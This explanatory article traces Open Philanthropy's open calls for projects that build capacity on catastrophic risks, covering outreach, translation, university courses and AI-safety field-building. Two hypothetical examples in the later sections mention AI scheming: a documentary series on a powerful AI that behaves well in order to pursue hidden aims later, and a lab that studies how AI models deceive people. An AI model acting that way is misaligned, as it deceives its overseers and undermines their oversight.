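# Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals to grow the catastrophic-risk community

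## Who issued the calls, and why they were open to anyone

Since July 2021, Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has published a series of open calls, or requests for proposals (RFPs), for projects that bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks. These risks, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control of advanced AI, could cause severe, possibly irreversible harm to people worldwide. In each call, the funder describes the work it wants to pay for and invites anyone to apply. Depending on the call, people could ask for money to run a summer school, start a magazine, translate essays, develop a university course or hold a conference.

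### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but Good Ventures remained its main partner.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It presented the change as part of a plan to work with many donors, and turned its program areas into funds that outsiders could pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. The organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, and just over $200 million of it came from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

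### The team, and what it means by capacity building

One team at Open Philanthropy issued all the calls. Nick Beckstead looked after the area part-time until early 2019, when Claire Zabel took over, according to Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). Bastian Stern and Eli Rose were working with her by 2020, and Asya Bergal joined in 2021.

The "EA" in that title stands for effective altruism, the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources, and the community around that idea. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Both terms also appeared in another early name for the team, Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth. By the spring of 2024 the team's name had become Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which refers to the risks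 rather than the philosophy.

Capacity building increases the number, skill or connections of people working on a problem. Direct work, which the funder also calls "object-level" work, is research, policy or engineering on the risk itself. Other Open Philanthropy teams, such as the biosecurity team, tried to make direct progress. In a 2022 hiring notice, Open Philanthropy described the capacity-building team as "at one level of indirection" from the same goals.

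In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, one of the later calls, Coefficient Giving says it is unlikely to fund an academic lab's research in general, but may well fund a training or mentorship program that the lab hosts. (Transformative AI is AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did.) The funder admits that the line between the two kinds of work can be fuzzy, and expects many grants to include some of each.

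Zabel said the line between direct work and recruiting was fuzzy because good direct work also draws people in. One conceptual insight can open several smaller research questions that newcomers can take on, and a new organization creates jobs for people who are ready to contribute but not to found something themselves. She thought direct work could be as effective at recruiting as projects designed for it.

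Zabel put the team's commitments at about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. In roughly the first ten weeks of 2022 it committed more than $65 million, though a few unusually large grants raised that figure, and some of the money went to programs that would regrant it later. In 2025 the team gave away more than $150 million, and by early 2026 it had 11 staff, up from four in March 2022.

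Most of this money did not go through the calls for proposals. The first, the outreach call, gave out a little over $5 million in its first thirteen months, while the team went on making much larger grants to established organizations. Zabel also warned against treating the totals as a measure of success. She guessed that the best tenth of the team's grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so one can learn little from a larger total without knowing which kind of grant it paid for.

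### From judging grants to creating them

Open calls are an exception to Open Philanthropy's usual practice. Its staff expect to find most grants by searching and networking, and it warned applicants that it almost never funds unsolicited proposals. For an ordinary grant, one staff investigator talks with the potential grantee and others who know the work, asks for written material, writes up the case and takes it to colleagues for a decision. This takes a lot of staff time and starts only once someone at the funder has noticed the project.

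Zabel's update of March 10, 2022, explains why her team began to work differently. It is a retrospective account, published almost eight months after the first call, but Zabel was one of the two people who wrote that call.

In her early years in the job, Zabel spent much of her time assessing whether opportunities cleared the bar for funding. A grant clears it if it should do more good than the last dollar the funder expects to spend on longtermist work. By 2022 she thought this question deserved less time, for three reasons.

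- She knew the main grantees well. The fifth evaluation of an organization is likely to teach a funder much less than the first.
- The team's own research, including a survey, suggested that past grants were mostly bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate.
- The money available for longtermist projects had risen a great deal. When there is more to spend, the last dollar buys less, and so the bar falls.

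If most familiar grants will clear the bar for funding, another week of checking will seldom change the decision. Unexplored ideas that look weaker may clear it too, but the grantmakers who could develop them into fundable projects are short of time. An open call suits this situation because staff write it once and strangers then bring them plans.

Zabel also argued that grantmakers spend long hours on borderline cases because these are the hardest to decide, even though the decision matters little if a grant's expected value really is near the bar. She thought more work would only rarely show that such a grant was excellent or harmful. Her review of her own record, in a comment under the update, modestly supports that judgment. She counted far more grants with disappointing results than refusals she regretted. Serious missed chances and grants that did meaningful harm were about equally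 common, and there were only a few of each.

Zabel's argument has a gap when applied to open calls, because its first reason holds only for organizations the team already knows. A stranger's application requires a first evaluation, the kind from which a funder learns the most, and Zabel does not show that it is safe to skimp on first evaluations. The better reading is that hours saved on old grantees became available for new applicants.

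### Counting hours as well as dollars

Second, the team changed how it measured itself. It had looked mainly at output per dollar, but for the open calls it began to consider how much useful longtermist work, adjusted for quality, it could expect per hour of labor. Zabel called this "time-effectiveness", as opposed to cost-effectiveness.

Her example compares two ways of getting someone to change careers. One is a grant to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose advisers talk with people about how to have more impact in their work. The other is a scholarship paid directly to the person. When a reader asked her in the comments to clarify the comparison, she listed the resources each uses per career change.

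| Input per career change | Career advising | Scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the funder | Moderate | Large |
| Time of the funder's staff | A little | Moderate |
| Time of 80,000 Hours advisers | A lot | None |

Zabel gave no figures, but invented ones show how the comparison works. Suppose that, per career change, advising costs $5,000 and takes 40 hours, one of them from the funder's staff, while a scholarship costs $65,000 and takes 10 hours, all from the funder's staff. The scholarship then costs $60,000 more and saves 30 hours, so it is the better choice if each hour saved is worth more than $2,000. Zabel wrote that she wanted a trusted rate for converting hours into dollars but did not have one. Output per hour was a rule of thumb for a period when, in her view, suitable people were scarcer than money.

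Whether scholarships or advising looks better depends largely on whose hours are counted. In one sentence of the update, Zabel refers to output per hour that "we" put in, which sounds like the funder's staff alone. By that measure advising is better, since it takes less staff time as well as less money. Scholarships are better only if the advisers' hours count too, and elsewhere Zabel says she means the labor of grantmakers and grantees together. She thought scholarships took more of Open Philanthropy's staff time per dollar granted than a grant to 80,000 Hours did, so the case for this kind of program did not rest on saving staff time.

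Another reader took Zabel to mean that scholarships would fail on cost-effectiveness and pass only on the new measure. She replied that many of the scholarships were also cost-effective enough to fund, because 80,000 Hours could use only a limited amount of money for advising, and the next-best use of the rest still did more good than the last dollar spent. The new measure more often changed what the team worked on first than what it would fund. It could also change her advice to someone choosing a project. Mentoring a few promising people for a low salary might do more good per dollar, while setting up a large advertising campaign for a good piece of writing might do more per hour. In 2022 she leaned toward the advertising campaign.

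This argument applies only partly to the calls for outreach projects and events. A scholarship can fund a career change with few other people involved, whereas a summer school needs organizers, teachers and mentors, who often come from the same small group whose time Zabel wanted to save. The stronger argument for those calls is the earlier one, that new projects would not reach the funder unless it asked for them.

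In the 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive still describes grantmaker time as scarce. The chief executive adds that helping to create new grantees takes far more labor per dollar at first than increasing grants to existing ones, though it can produce better results later. The other half of Zabel's premise, that money was plentiful, looks less secure, because the same letter lists funding and talent as main bottlenecks in technical AI safety in early 2025.

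### The worry about names and reputations

A funder trying to save time will be tempted by shortcuts, and Zabel was uneasy about some of them. She feared that her team would favor projects with impressive numbers or prestigious people, partly because others reward grantmakers for reporting these. She also expected that as the team grew, she would have to rely more on trust and metrics and less on her own view of each project.

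One reader pressed the point further, writing that effective altruism is a small community and that longtermist funders care a good deal about whether an applicant shares their aims. Relying on a familiar name is less work than finding this out about an unknown person, the reader argued, so evaluators might come to rely on reputation. Zabel agreed and called these "things to watch really closely for", but she did not propose a safeguard.

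The objection is especially serious for an open call, which works only if staff properly consider applicants they don't know. Zabel's other regrets could work against this. She thought she had asked grantees for too much information for too long, and wished she had argued harder for promising bets when the evidence was thin, which is when reputation is often the main thing left to judge by.

### The calls

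Bergal and Zabel (2021) opened the first call on July 16, 2021, with *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*. Rose (2022) renewed the call in August 2022 with *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, which also reported on the first year. Six days later, the team asked for translators in Rose and Waldmann's *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (2022).

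The opening date of the course call is less certain. It was under way by August 2021, when a forecasting course received a grant that Good Ventures lists as *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)*. In August 2024 Rose and Bergal announced the call on transformative AI and a companion call, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, which together replaced the outreach call. CSDE (2026), a research center at the University of Washington, was still advertising the companion call in March 2026. The team also ran separate programs for student-group organizers, career changes and undergraduate scholarships, which the table leaves out.

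| Call | Opened | What it sought | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach projects | July 16, 2021 | Programs for promising young people; projects that spread content about the long-term future | Renewed August 2022; replaced August 2024 |
| University course development | By August 2021 | New university courses, or free online versions of existing ones | Closed "for the foreseeable future" as of March 2026 (Coefficient Giving) |
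| Outreach projects, renewal of the 2021 call | August 17, 2022 | The same program, with a longer list of suggested projects | Replaced August 2024 |
| Translation of web content | August 23, 2022 | Bilingual people to translate, or to supervise professional translators | Individual grants ended November 7, 2023 (Rose and Waldmann) |
| Capacity to address risks from transformative AI | August 14, 2024 | Training, events, groups and media about advanced AI | Open in August 2026 (Coefficient Giving) |
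| Programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism and other topics | August 2024 | Fellowships, courses, conferences, retreats and similar activities | Open in March 2026 (CSDE) |

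## The 2021 outreach call, its 2022 renewal and the translation program

In July 2021, Bergal and Zabel invited proposals for programs aimed at promising young people, and for projects that would bring good content about the long-term future to large audiences. They wanted ambitious projects that could run for many years. They explained in a footnote that the team wanted more people to do longtermist work and had not thought through how valuable the same outreach would be for other causes.

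### Programs for people aged 15 to 25

Bergal and Zabel called young people "promising" if they were likely to become good at things that matter for the long-term future, such as research, founding organizations, rising to senior posts or explaining ideas. They hoped these people would later go into fields such as AI alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), biosecurity or national security. A later version of the description on the Open Philanthropy website put reducing global catastrophic risks ahead of improving the long-term future, but was otherwise barely changed.

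Bergal and Zabel thought the best programs would take people aged 15 to 25 with unusual gifts in, say, science, philosophy or debate, and introduce them to people already working on the long-term future. They chose the age range partly because of a survey in which people with promising longtermist careers said when they wished they had first encountered these ideas. Programs could cover effective altruism, longtermism, global catastrophic risks or "rationality", which in this community means the study and practice of reasoning well. Bergal and Zabel especially encouraged programs that could grow to hundreds or even tens of thousands of participants a year, and programs for people living far from the community's usual centers.

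They made up five programs to show what they had in mind. One was a free two-week summer school in Oxford on longtermism for high-school students, chosen by signs of talent such as test scores or a place in an academic Olympiad. Many longtermists worked in Oxford and could teach there, and a paid trip to the city would appeal to teenagers. Another was a one-week summer program on effective altruism in Berkeley, combined with a $20,000 scholarship for undergraduates. Bergal and Zabel saw that this would attract people who only wanted the money, and suggested essays and interviews to find those with a real interest. (That may not work very well, since $20,000 is also a good reason to write a convincing essay.)

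They doubted that any of these plans would work as written. Founders usually have to change a plan several times as they get to know their audience, so applicants without much of a track record should start with a small pilot.

The team had already funded similar programs. The European Summer Program on Rationality, a workshop for mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, received $510,000 over two years, according to the grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality*. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who teach a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction", received $1.5 million over two years for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Their plans for the money included student fellowships, research and a speaker series.

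Bergal and Zabel called this a sensitive area because a program could expose young people to bad experiences. They wanted staff who knew how to discuss new ideas with young people while respecting their intellectual independence, and they referred applicants for advice to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement. But they did not require safeguards such as background checks in the call itself, and they encouraged people to have a low bar for applying, so any screening had to happen when Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications.

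A reader, Adam Steinberg, complained in a comment that the call was mostly about elite students heading for university. Steinberg thought people entering other professions, including blue-collar ones, could use the same ideas in their jobs, giving and politics. His description of the call is fair, since Open Philanthropy was looking for people who might do a great deal of longtermist work rather than trying to change how large numbers of people voted or gave.

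### Spreading good content

The content projects could be podcasts, YouTube channels, magazines, books (including fiction) or free online courses open to anyone (MOOCs). Bergal and Zabel wanted accurate, nuanced content and encouraged native speakers of major languages other than English to apply. They also welcomed people who would promote existing work. Many longtermists had told them that a particular essay or video was central to their own change of direction, so Bergal and Zabel guessed that promoting work with a strong record might often do more good per unit of effort than creating something new.

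Their invented examples here were shorter. One was a MOOC on AI safety, described only as covering existing work in the field. Another was a project to buy social media advertising for episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in collaboration with 80,000 Hours, and try to get as many downloads as possible. Downloads are easy to count, and Zabel later worried that her team would favor projects with impressive numbers. The two authors named three models: the podcast itself, Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI alignment, and Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox.

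Bergal and Zabel thought the main danger was carelessness. Someone who first meets an idea in a distorted form may reject it for good, even if a better account would have persuaded them. They also warned of political and social risks in some countries, which became important once the team started paying for translations.

### How an application worked

The process changed little between the first call and Rose's renewal of August 2022.

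1. The applicant sent a short pre-proposal. By 2022 this was mainly a project description of under 750 words, and people with several ideas could send several.
2. If staff were interested, they invited the applicant to send more information.
3. Someone who was not ready to commit to a project could ask for a planning grant, which paid for up to three months of developing and testing the idea.
4. With the applicant's permission, staff could refer the application to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, which had expressed interest in paying for the same kinds of work.
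5. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply to everyone within two months.

Applications had no deadline, and the team promised at least a month's notice before closing the form. People who wanted to help with someone else's project could fill in a separate form. Rose told one reader that people could apply before they had found collaborators, although staff might ask them to come back with a fuller plan.

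Applicants referred to those two funds could still receive Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy had recommended $7,783,000 over two years for the funds to give out, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

### What the renewal added

Rose kept the original project types and added several more. One was field-building for AI safety, or bringing more suitable people into AI safety research. Rose's example was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by a Cambridge effective altruism group. Rose also invited events and writing on how to reason well, advertising for good content, field-building for other longtermist causes, and projects to make effective altruism more accessible outside its usual centers, especially outside the English-speaking West.

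Much of this was a change of emphasis, since the 2021 call already described a hypothetical AI safety workshop and a hypothetical rationality workshop, and asked for content in other languages. But the renewal broadened the intended audience. Rose wrote of people "high-school-aged and up", dropping the upper age limit of 25, and told a reader that projects for mid-career professionals in technology could qualify. A footnote allowed general outreach about effective altruism that did not focus on longtermism. When another reader asked about diversity, Rose said the team had recently been particularly excited about outreach in non-Western and non-English-speaking countries.

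### The first year's results

Rose reported 93 applications in the introduction and 94 in the detailed count. About 24 of the 94 seemed unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism. The other 70 fared as follows.

| Outcome | Applications | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 25 | 36% |
| Rejected | 28 | 40% |
| Referred to another fund | 15 | 21% |
| Still under evaluation | 1 | 1% |
| Withdrawn (as Rose recalled) | 1 | 1% |

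Open Philanthropy therefore funded about 27% of all applications and 36% of the relevant ones, which are high rates for a call that anyone could answer. Among the 53 relevant applications that it either funded or rejected, the rate was 47%. Some of the 15 referred applicants may have got money elsewhere, so between 36% and 57% of relevant applicants were funded by someone, leaving aside the two unresolved cases.

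The program gave out a little over $5 million, or just over $200,000 per funded application. The typical grant was probably smaller. The largest first-year grant described below was $730,000, about a seventh of the total, and without it the average for the other 24 applications falls to roughly $180,000. A three-month planning grant would have been far smaller. Some successful applicants also received more than one grant, so the average per grant was lower than the average per application.

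Rose wrote that the program was limited by the number and quality of applications, not by available funding. A year earlier, when a reader asked how much the team would spend, Bergal had said there was no set maximum. Good applications therefore did not compete with one another. The team would have funded a 26th project if it had been good enough, and the 28 rejected applicants presumably failed on the merits of their plans. The program received about five relevant applications a month, which is not many given that it was willing to consider annual budgets in the millions.

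### Four of the funded projects

Rose chose these projects to show variety, so they are not a fair sample of the 25.

Neha Singh ran the Eon Essay Contest on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. High-school, undergraduate and graduate students from any country could submit an essay of up to 1,200 words for a top prize of $15,000, according to Eon Essay Contest's *Announcing a Student Essay Contest on The Precipice*. Singh offered free copies of the book to students who couldn't otherwise get it, and offered to tell entrants about other outreach programs. Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest* records two grants from October 2021 totaling $195,470, for books, prizes and people to review the essays. An earlier version of the page put the total at $240,000. Later contests got less, with $73,000 in 2023 and, according to Good Ventures' *Eon Essay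 Contest*, $76,382 in 2024.

Clara Collier edits *Asterisk*, a quarterly magazine that aims to publish clear, deeply researched writing on complicated questions. Its launch announcement described the intended readers as people who care about improving the world but don't routinely read the effective altruism forum. The 2021 call had suggested a new magazine, though one about transformative technologies. Open Philanthropy gave $730,000 to launch *Asterisk* in January 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Asterisk 2023* records a second grant of $937,231, and its *Obelus*, named after the recipient, records a third of $1,134,769 in May 2024. The three grants come to $2.8 million, so the call eventually led Open Philanthropy to spend far more than the first-year total of $5 million.

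Jason Xiao and Sam Huang ran the **Apollo Fellowship**, a summer camp for high-school and first-year college students who took part in competitive debate. It covered philosophy and technology, including AI, longtermism and utilitarianism. Open Philanthropy made four grants for it, totaling about $321,838.

**Translations in Brazil and Japan.** Ramiro Peres of EA Brazil and Luis Costigan of EA Japan received money to have articles, essays and videos about effective altruism translated into Portuguese and Japanese. Peres writes in *Translations in Brazil* that he applied in June 2022 and received the grant in August, which fits the promised two months.

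Peres had expected an easy project. The plan was to finish by October, in time for an online course at a Brazilian university, but until December nobody was sure who had to give permission for what. One author sent a translator to a former employer, which advised against translating the text because it was out of date, even though the movement's handbook included it. The problem eased when much of the material on the effective altruism forum came under an open license.

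The published translations came to about 56,100 words, including a glossary of about 20,000. Peres said the effort had "sort of" worked. The university course could use the texts, but they attracted less attention than Peres had hoped. Peres concluded that buying advertisements was probably a better way to get traffic unless a translation supported a larger community-building project.

### Why translation got its own program

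In their separate call for translators, Rose and Waldmann compared a translator to a miniature copy of the author. Nate Soares spent some hours writing the essay "On Caring", which found readers and, Rose thought, did some good. As far as Rose knew, it had no French translation. Its translator would reach some fraction as many readers as Soares, and so have some fraction of the effect, without having to write as well. Translators can also wait to see which texts succeed and translate only the best one in ten or one in a hundred.

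The argument depends heavily on that choice, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an essay took 40 hours to write, and a translation takes 10 hours but reaches a tenth as many readers. The translator then does 40% as much good per hour as the author did. But if the essay was ten times as valuable as a typical one that took equally long, the translator does four times as much good per hour as a typical writer.

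Rose listed things that this comparison leaves out. Somebody still has to get the translation to readers, and readers who don't know English may struggle to act on what they learn, because many jobs and events are in English-speaking places. But they are also less likely to come across the same ideas elsewhere, so the translation deserves more of the credit if they do act.

Applicants could translate texts themselves or hire and supervise professionals at Open Philanthropy's expense. Rose recommended supervising, since one person can check the work of several translators. The suggested texts included the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and Miles's videos. The program left books for later because they require a publisher's agreement. Most languages with over five million speakers qualified, and the team paid by the hour at its estimate of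 the market rate for good freelancers.

In a small pilot supervised by Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, a few professionals and a few bilingual members of the effective altruism community had translated texts into Portuguese. Costa judged the translations without knowing who had produced them and found the best work of both groups about equally good. Rose said that a small sample with one judge was not much evidence, but later told a reader that the pilot had strengthened an existing belief that many bilingual people can translate well without training.

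The commenter Joseph Lemien objected that being bilingual does not make someone a translator. Rose replied that a supervisor mainly needs to recognize a good translation, which is easier than producing one, and that the texts had to be faithful but did not need literary polish. Another commenter, Samin, who worked on Russian translations, had found that most people miss serious mistakes in a translation that reads smoothly. Google Translate had made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent Samin's project a test piece. This is one project's experience, but it matters for Rose's plan, which depended on supervisors catching such mistakes. Samin's project eventually hired two translators from the community.

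### The argument for waiting

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours had advised against most such work in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018). He drew mainly on experience with China but thought many of the arguments applied to other languages too.

Todd's first worry was "lock-in". Articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change, so a bad introduction can harm outreach for years. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning money to give away, although it had said many times that this was usually not the best option. The ideas are also hard to translate. An early Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. (A Polish reader of the 2022 call reported that even "doing the most good" was awkward in Polish.) Many English texts were also out of date, so translating them would spread old views.

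Todd also doubted that mass outreach was the right approach in any language. He argued that someone who puts in ten times the effort of a casual supporter, and uses it ten times as well, has a hundred times the impact. He thought it better to find a few such people through personal contacts, build a community of around 100, and test written material on them before publishing it. He pointed to a survey in which personal referral was the most common way into the movement, which suggests that people would still join without publicity.

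Rose agreed that translations should be good, that local work should accompany them, and that political conditions called for caution in some languages. But Rose did not think these were reasons to keep delaying translation into languages such as French, Spanish or Japanese, where the political risks were lower.

This addresses only part of Todd's case. Todd also advised waiting longer the more a culture differed from the English-speaking world, and low political risk does not make Japan culturally closer. Japanese was among the four languages for which Todd would have waited longest, along with Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Rose's list of wanted languages included Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

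By then, Todd had moved somewhat closer to Rose's position. In a later comment, Todd admitted perhaps having been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and thought the movement was now better placed to expand. Todd still preferred to build a capable team of native speakers first and then invest heavily, rather than expand piecemeal.

Other readers questioned whether translation was needed. Paul Lang thought that German graduates under 35 read English well. Peres said much the same of most of the likely recruits in Brazil, but added that people are still more likely to read what is in their own language. Javier Prieto suggested delaying funding for some randomly chosen languages by a year or two and comparing them with the rest. Rose declined because delay would have serious drawbacks and the languages were too few and too different for the comparison to be very informative.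 The statistical point is sound, but it also means that the program could not produce strong evidence of its own effect.

### From part-time grants to larger projects

The team gradually raised the minimum commitment, from five hours a week to 20 in March 2023, and in November 2023 it stopped making part-time grants to individuals. By then it had made around 40 of them, totaling about $950,000, or roughly $24,000 on average. It now wanted people who would work on translation full-time for at least half a year, hire and check other translators, and ideally get the translations published where the intended readers would see them.

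Rose and Waldmann gave the team's limited capacity as the reason for the change. This qualifies the earlier statement that the outreach program was held back only by a lack of applications. Even if money was plentiful, someone had to assess every $24,000 grant, and Rose and Waldmann had warned from the start that they might turn away good translators because they didn't have time to guide them. The change also brought the program closer to what Todd had recommended, though for a different reason.

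Open Philanthropy initiated talks with a group that had translated texts into Portuguese for seven years and described its work in *Translations the Portuguese experience*. The group's members unanimously decided that they did not need a grant, because they all meant to continue as volunteers.

Spending continued after the part-time grants ended. Open Philanthropy put its total for translation projects at $1,545,047 in March 2024 and about $1,766,000 in April 2025. Both totals include organizations in France, Germany, Norway and Japan and individuals working in 13 languages. A Vietnamese group joined the list of recipients between the two dates. Tlön, which translates and distributes texts on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism, is not on the list, but according to Good Ventures it received a grant of $653,072, about 27 times the average part-time grant.

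## The calls for university courses, AI safety field-building and events

Open Philanthropy ran a separate program, its course development grants, to get the same subjects into ordinary university teaching. It paid academics to design new courses or to turn their existing in-person courses into free online ones.

### Grants for university courses

Open Philanthropy wanted courses on technical AI alignment, the long-run effects of AI (such as how human-level systems would affect economic growth), biological risks worse than COVID-19, effective altruism, and longtermism. It also wanted survey courses on catastrophic risks, which could include nuclear war and extreme climate change. Academics could propose other topics relevant to the long-term future, which is probably how a Berkeley course on forecasting qualified.

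Effective altruism and longtermism also guide much of the funder's own grantmaking, so one might worry that it was paying universities to teach its outlook. Open Philanthropy said it would be excited to fund people who took original or critical approaches to any of the topics, and it suggested courses on the philosophical case for and against longtermism. Teachers could also change a course after receiving the money, as long as they kept to the agreed topic. But critics still needed the funder's approval to get a grant, and it is hard to tell from the titles of the funded courses how many applied.

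An application needed only a one-page outline with a guess at enrollment, a short reading list, a budget and a CV. Academics in any country could apply, alone or with colleagues. Other things being equal, Open Philanthropy preferred courses that would attract many students, though it would consider a small graduate seminar that looked especially good in other ways.

The money could cover a summer's salary, graduate assistants, up to $10,000 for guest speakers, or a "buyout", which pays a university to release someone from other teaching. Open Philanthropy would also contribute to the university's overheads, up to 10% of the direct costs. It expected mid-career academics who needed a summer salary or a buyout to receive roughly $30,000 to $50,000 in total.

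Many grants fell outside that range. Jared Moore's course on the philosophy of AI received $15,524 in July 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $27,555 for Adam Elga and Calvin Baker's undergraduate seminar on longtermism and existential risk. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development* dates that grant to September 2022. Daniel Brown's course on AI alignment received $31,773 in August 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois $58,141 for Ben Levinstein's "Computation and Humanity's Future", which was to combine AI alignment with other questions in computer science and philosophy. The Berkeley forecasting course, the earliest of these, received $53,983 over two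 years, according to Good Ventures.

Michael Specter received a larger grant of $110,000 in September 2022 to teach two courses on existential risks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*. He had already received a grant in November 2021 to develop and teach the same courses, so the program sometimes paid for repeat teaching as well as development.

One grant went to a course outside any university. Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* records $30,000 for an online course on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks reach their decisions by examining their inner workings. Sincxpress planned to distribute the course through Udemy, a commercial teaching platform, and post some free material on YouTube.

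These seven grants average about $47,000, but the median is just under $32,000, near the bottom of the guideline. Coefficient Giving lists 17 past grantees or teams. If the others cost about as much as these, all 17 cost roughly $500,000 to $800,000, far less than the $2.8 million that went to *Asterisk*. Eight of the 17 entries mention longtermism or effective altruism, and five concern AI. None mentions biological risks, although the funder had asked for courses on them.

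After the course ended, the teacher had to send in the syllabus, enrollment figures, student evaluations, half a page on how the teaching had gone and, if the university allowed it, the final exam or paper. Open Philanthropy hoped that teachers would give each course at least three times but did not require it. A $40,000 course that attracts 30 students each time costs about $1,300 per student if it runs once and about $440 if it runs three times. The funder could learn from the required reports whether students came and whether they liked the course, but not whether any of them later worked on the risks.

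Open Philanthropy was still taking applications for the course grants in September 2025. Coefficient Giving had closed the program by March 2026, without giving a reason in its notice. Lecturers with an idea for a new course may still be able to apply through the call for programs and events. When Rose and Bergal opened that call in 2024, they included courses but added a footnote sending applicants with new university courses to the course grants. By early 2026, the call still listed courses, but the footnote was gone.

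### The call on transformative AI

Two calls replaced the outreach call, and Rose and Bergal posted both on the Effective Altruism Forum on August 13, 2024. The AI call appeared on LessWrong, a related discussion site, on August 14, so it may be dated to either day.

In the AI call, Rose and Bergal wrote that the coming decades might bring transformative AI, that nobody yet knew whether the change would go well, and that people could do useful work now to improve the odds. They wanted projects with at least one of three aims:

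- to help new people start working on the risks, including people from outside computer science;
- to support people already in the field, for instance by helping them meet one another;
- to improve public discussion of transformative AI and its possible effects, good and bad.

The last aim goes beyond the usual idea of capacity building, since a good documentary might improve public debate without persuading any viewers to change careers. Rose and Bergal allowed for this by writing of building "society's capacity" to deal with the risks, which is broader than increasing the number of people who work on them.

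Besides technical alignment research, the call covered several other fields, including testing AI models for dangerous abilities, forecasting, government policy, information security and the economics of AI. Individuals and organizations could apply for part-time or full-time projects. Grants had no fixed amount, according to *Open call*, UC Santa Cruz's notice to its researchers, and could range from a small sum for one person to several years' support for an organization.

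### What the AI call would pay for

**Training and mentorship.** Rose and Bergal named three programs the team had already funded. BlueDot runs online courses on AI safety and governance, MATS runs in-person research and seminar programs in Berkeley, and ML4Good runs short, intensive AI safety courses. The ML4Good courses were in Europe in 2024, but the version of the call that Coefficient Giving had online in August 2026 described them as "around the world". The team had funded several technical alignment programs and would fund more, but it thought other subjects might be relatively neglected. These included compute governance, which concerns rules for the chips and data centers that AI depends on, and the security of the most advanced models. One hypothetical example was an online course for software engineers who wanted to move into securing those models.

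**Events.** The team had not funded many events about advanced AI. Rose and Bergal named only one, a 2023 alignment workshop in New Orleans hosted by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. They were most interested in events that introduced newcomers to experienced people, reached a new audience, gave people doing a kind of work their first place to meet, or brought together people who saw the risks differently, such as a conference for people in AI safety and AI ethics. They also suggested a conference at which economists would apply their methods to transformative AI. Both conferences would depend on attracting established professionals.

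Groups could meet online or in person and form around a place, a profession or another shared interest. Rose and Bergal gave AI Safety Tokyo as an example of a local group, though they did not say whether the team had funded it. They also imagined a New York reading group for machine-learning engineers who wanted to learn about AI safety. University groups had to use a separate application.

For media and other resources, Rose and Bergal wanted books, newsletters, films, podcasts and teaching materials, on neglected topics or on familiar ones presented to a new audience. They named no funded project in this category. One of their hypothetical projects was a documentary series about whether a powerful AI system might scheme, meaning behave well so that it could pursue hidden aims later. The series would show realistically how this could happen and include thoughtful arguments on both sides.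 This resembles the 2021 request for accurate, nuanced content, but with AI as the subject.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Bergal wrote that, in the team's experience, programs and events can have a sizable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas content such as a film or a magazine usually has to be exceptional. Bergal suspected that meeting others at a similar stage makes people take a career change more seriously than reading about it online does, but called this a generalization from anecdotes. If Bergal is right, ordinary organizers are more likely than ordinary writers to succeed under the AI call.

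The remaining category, infrastructure, was open-ended. It included online discussion platforms, shared offices, event spaces and career advice like that offered by 80,000 Hours and Successif. Rose and Bergal gave no hypothetical examples for this category, but a grant to Meridian, a shared space in Cambridge, England, shows what such a project can cost, although the grant description does not mention the call. Open Philanthropy gave Meridian £717,807 (about $957,080) over three years for events, fellowships, office expenses and salaries.

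### The university lab

Rose and Bergal illustrate the limits of capacity building with a university lab, which might get money for training but probably not for its general research. Suppose a professor who studies how AI models can deceive people asks for $300,000. The application fits the call if the money is for a summer program in which ten newcomers learn to do this research alongside the lab's members, but it probably belongs elsewhere if the money is for computing time and the salaries of the lab's existing researchers.

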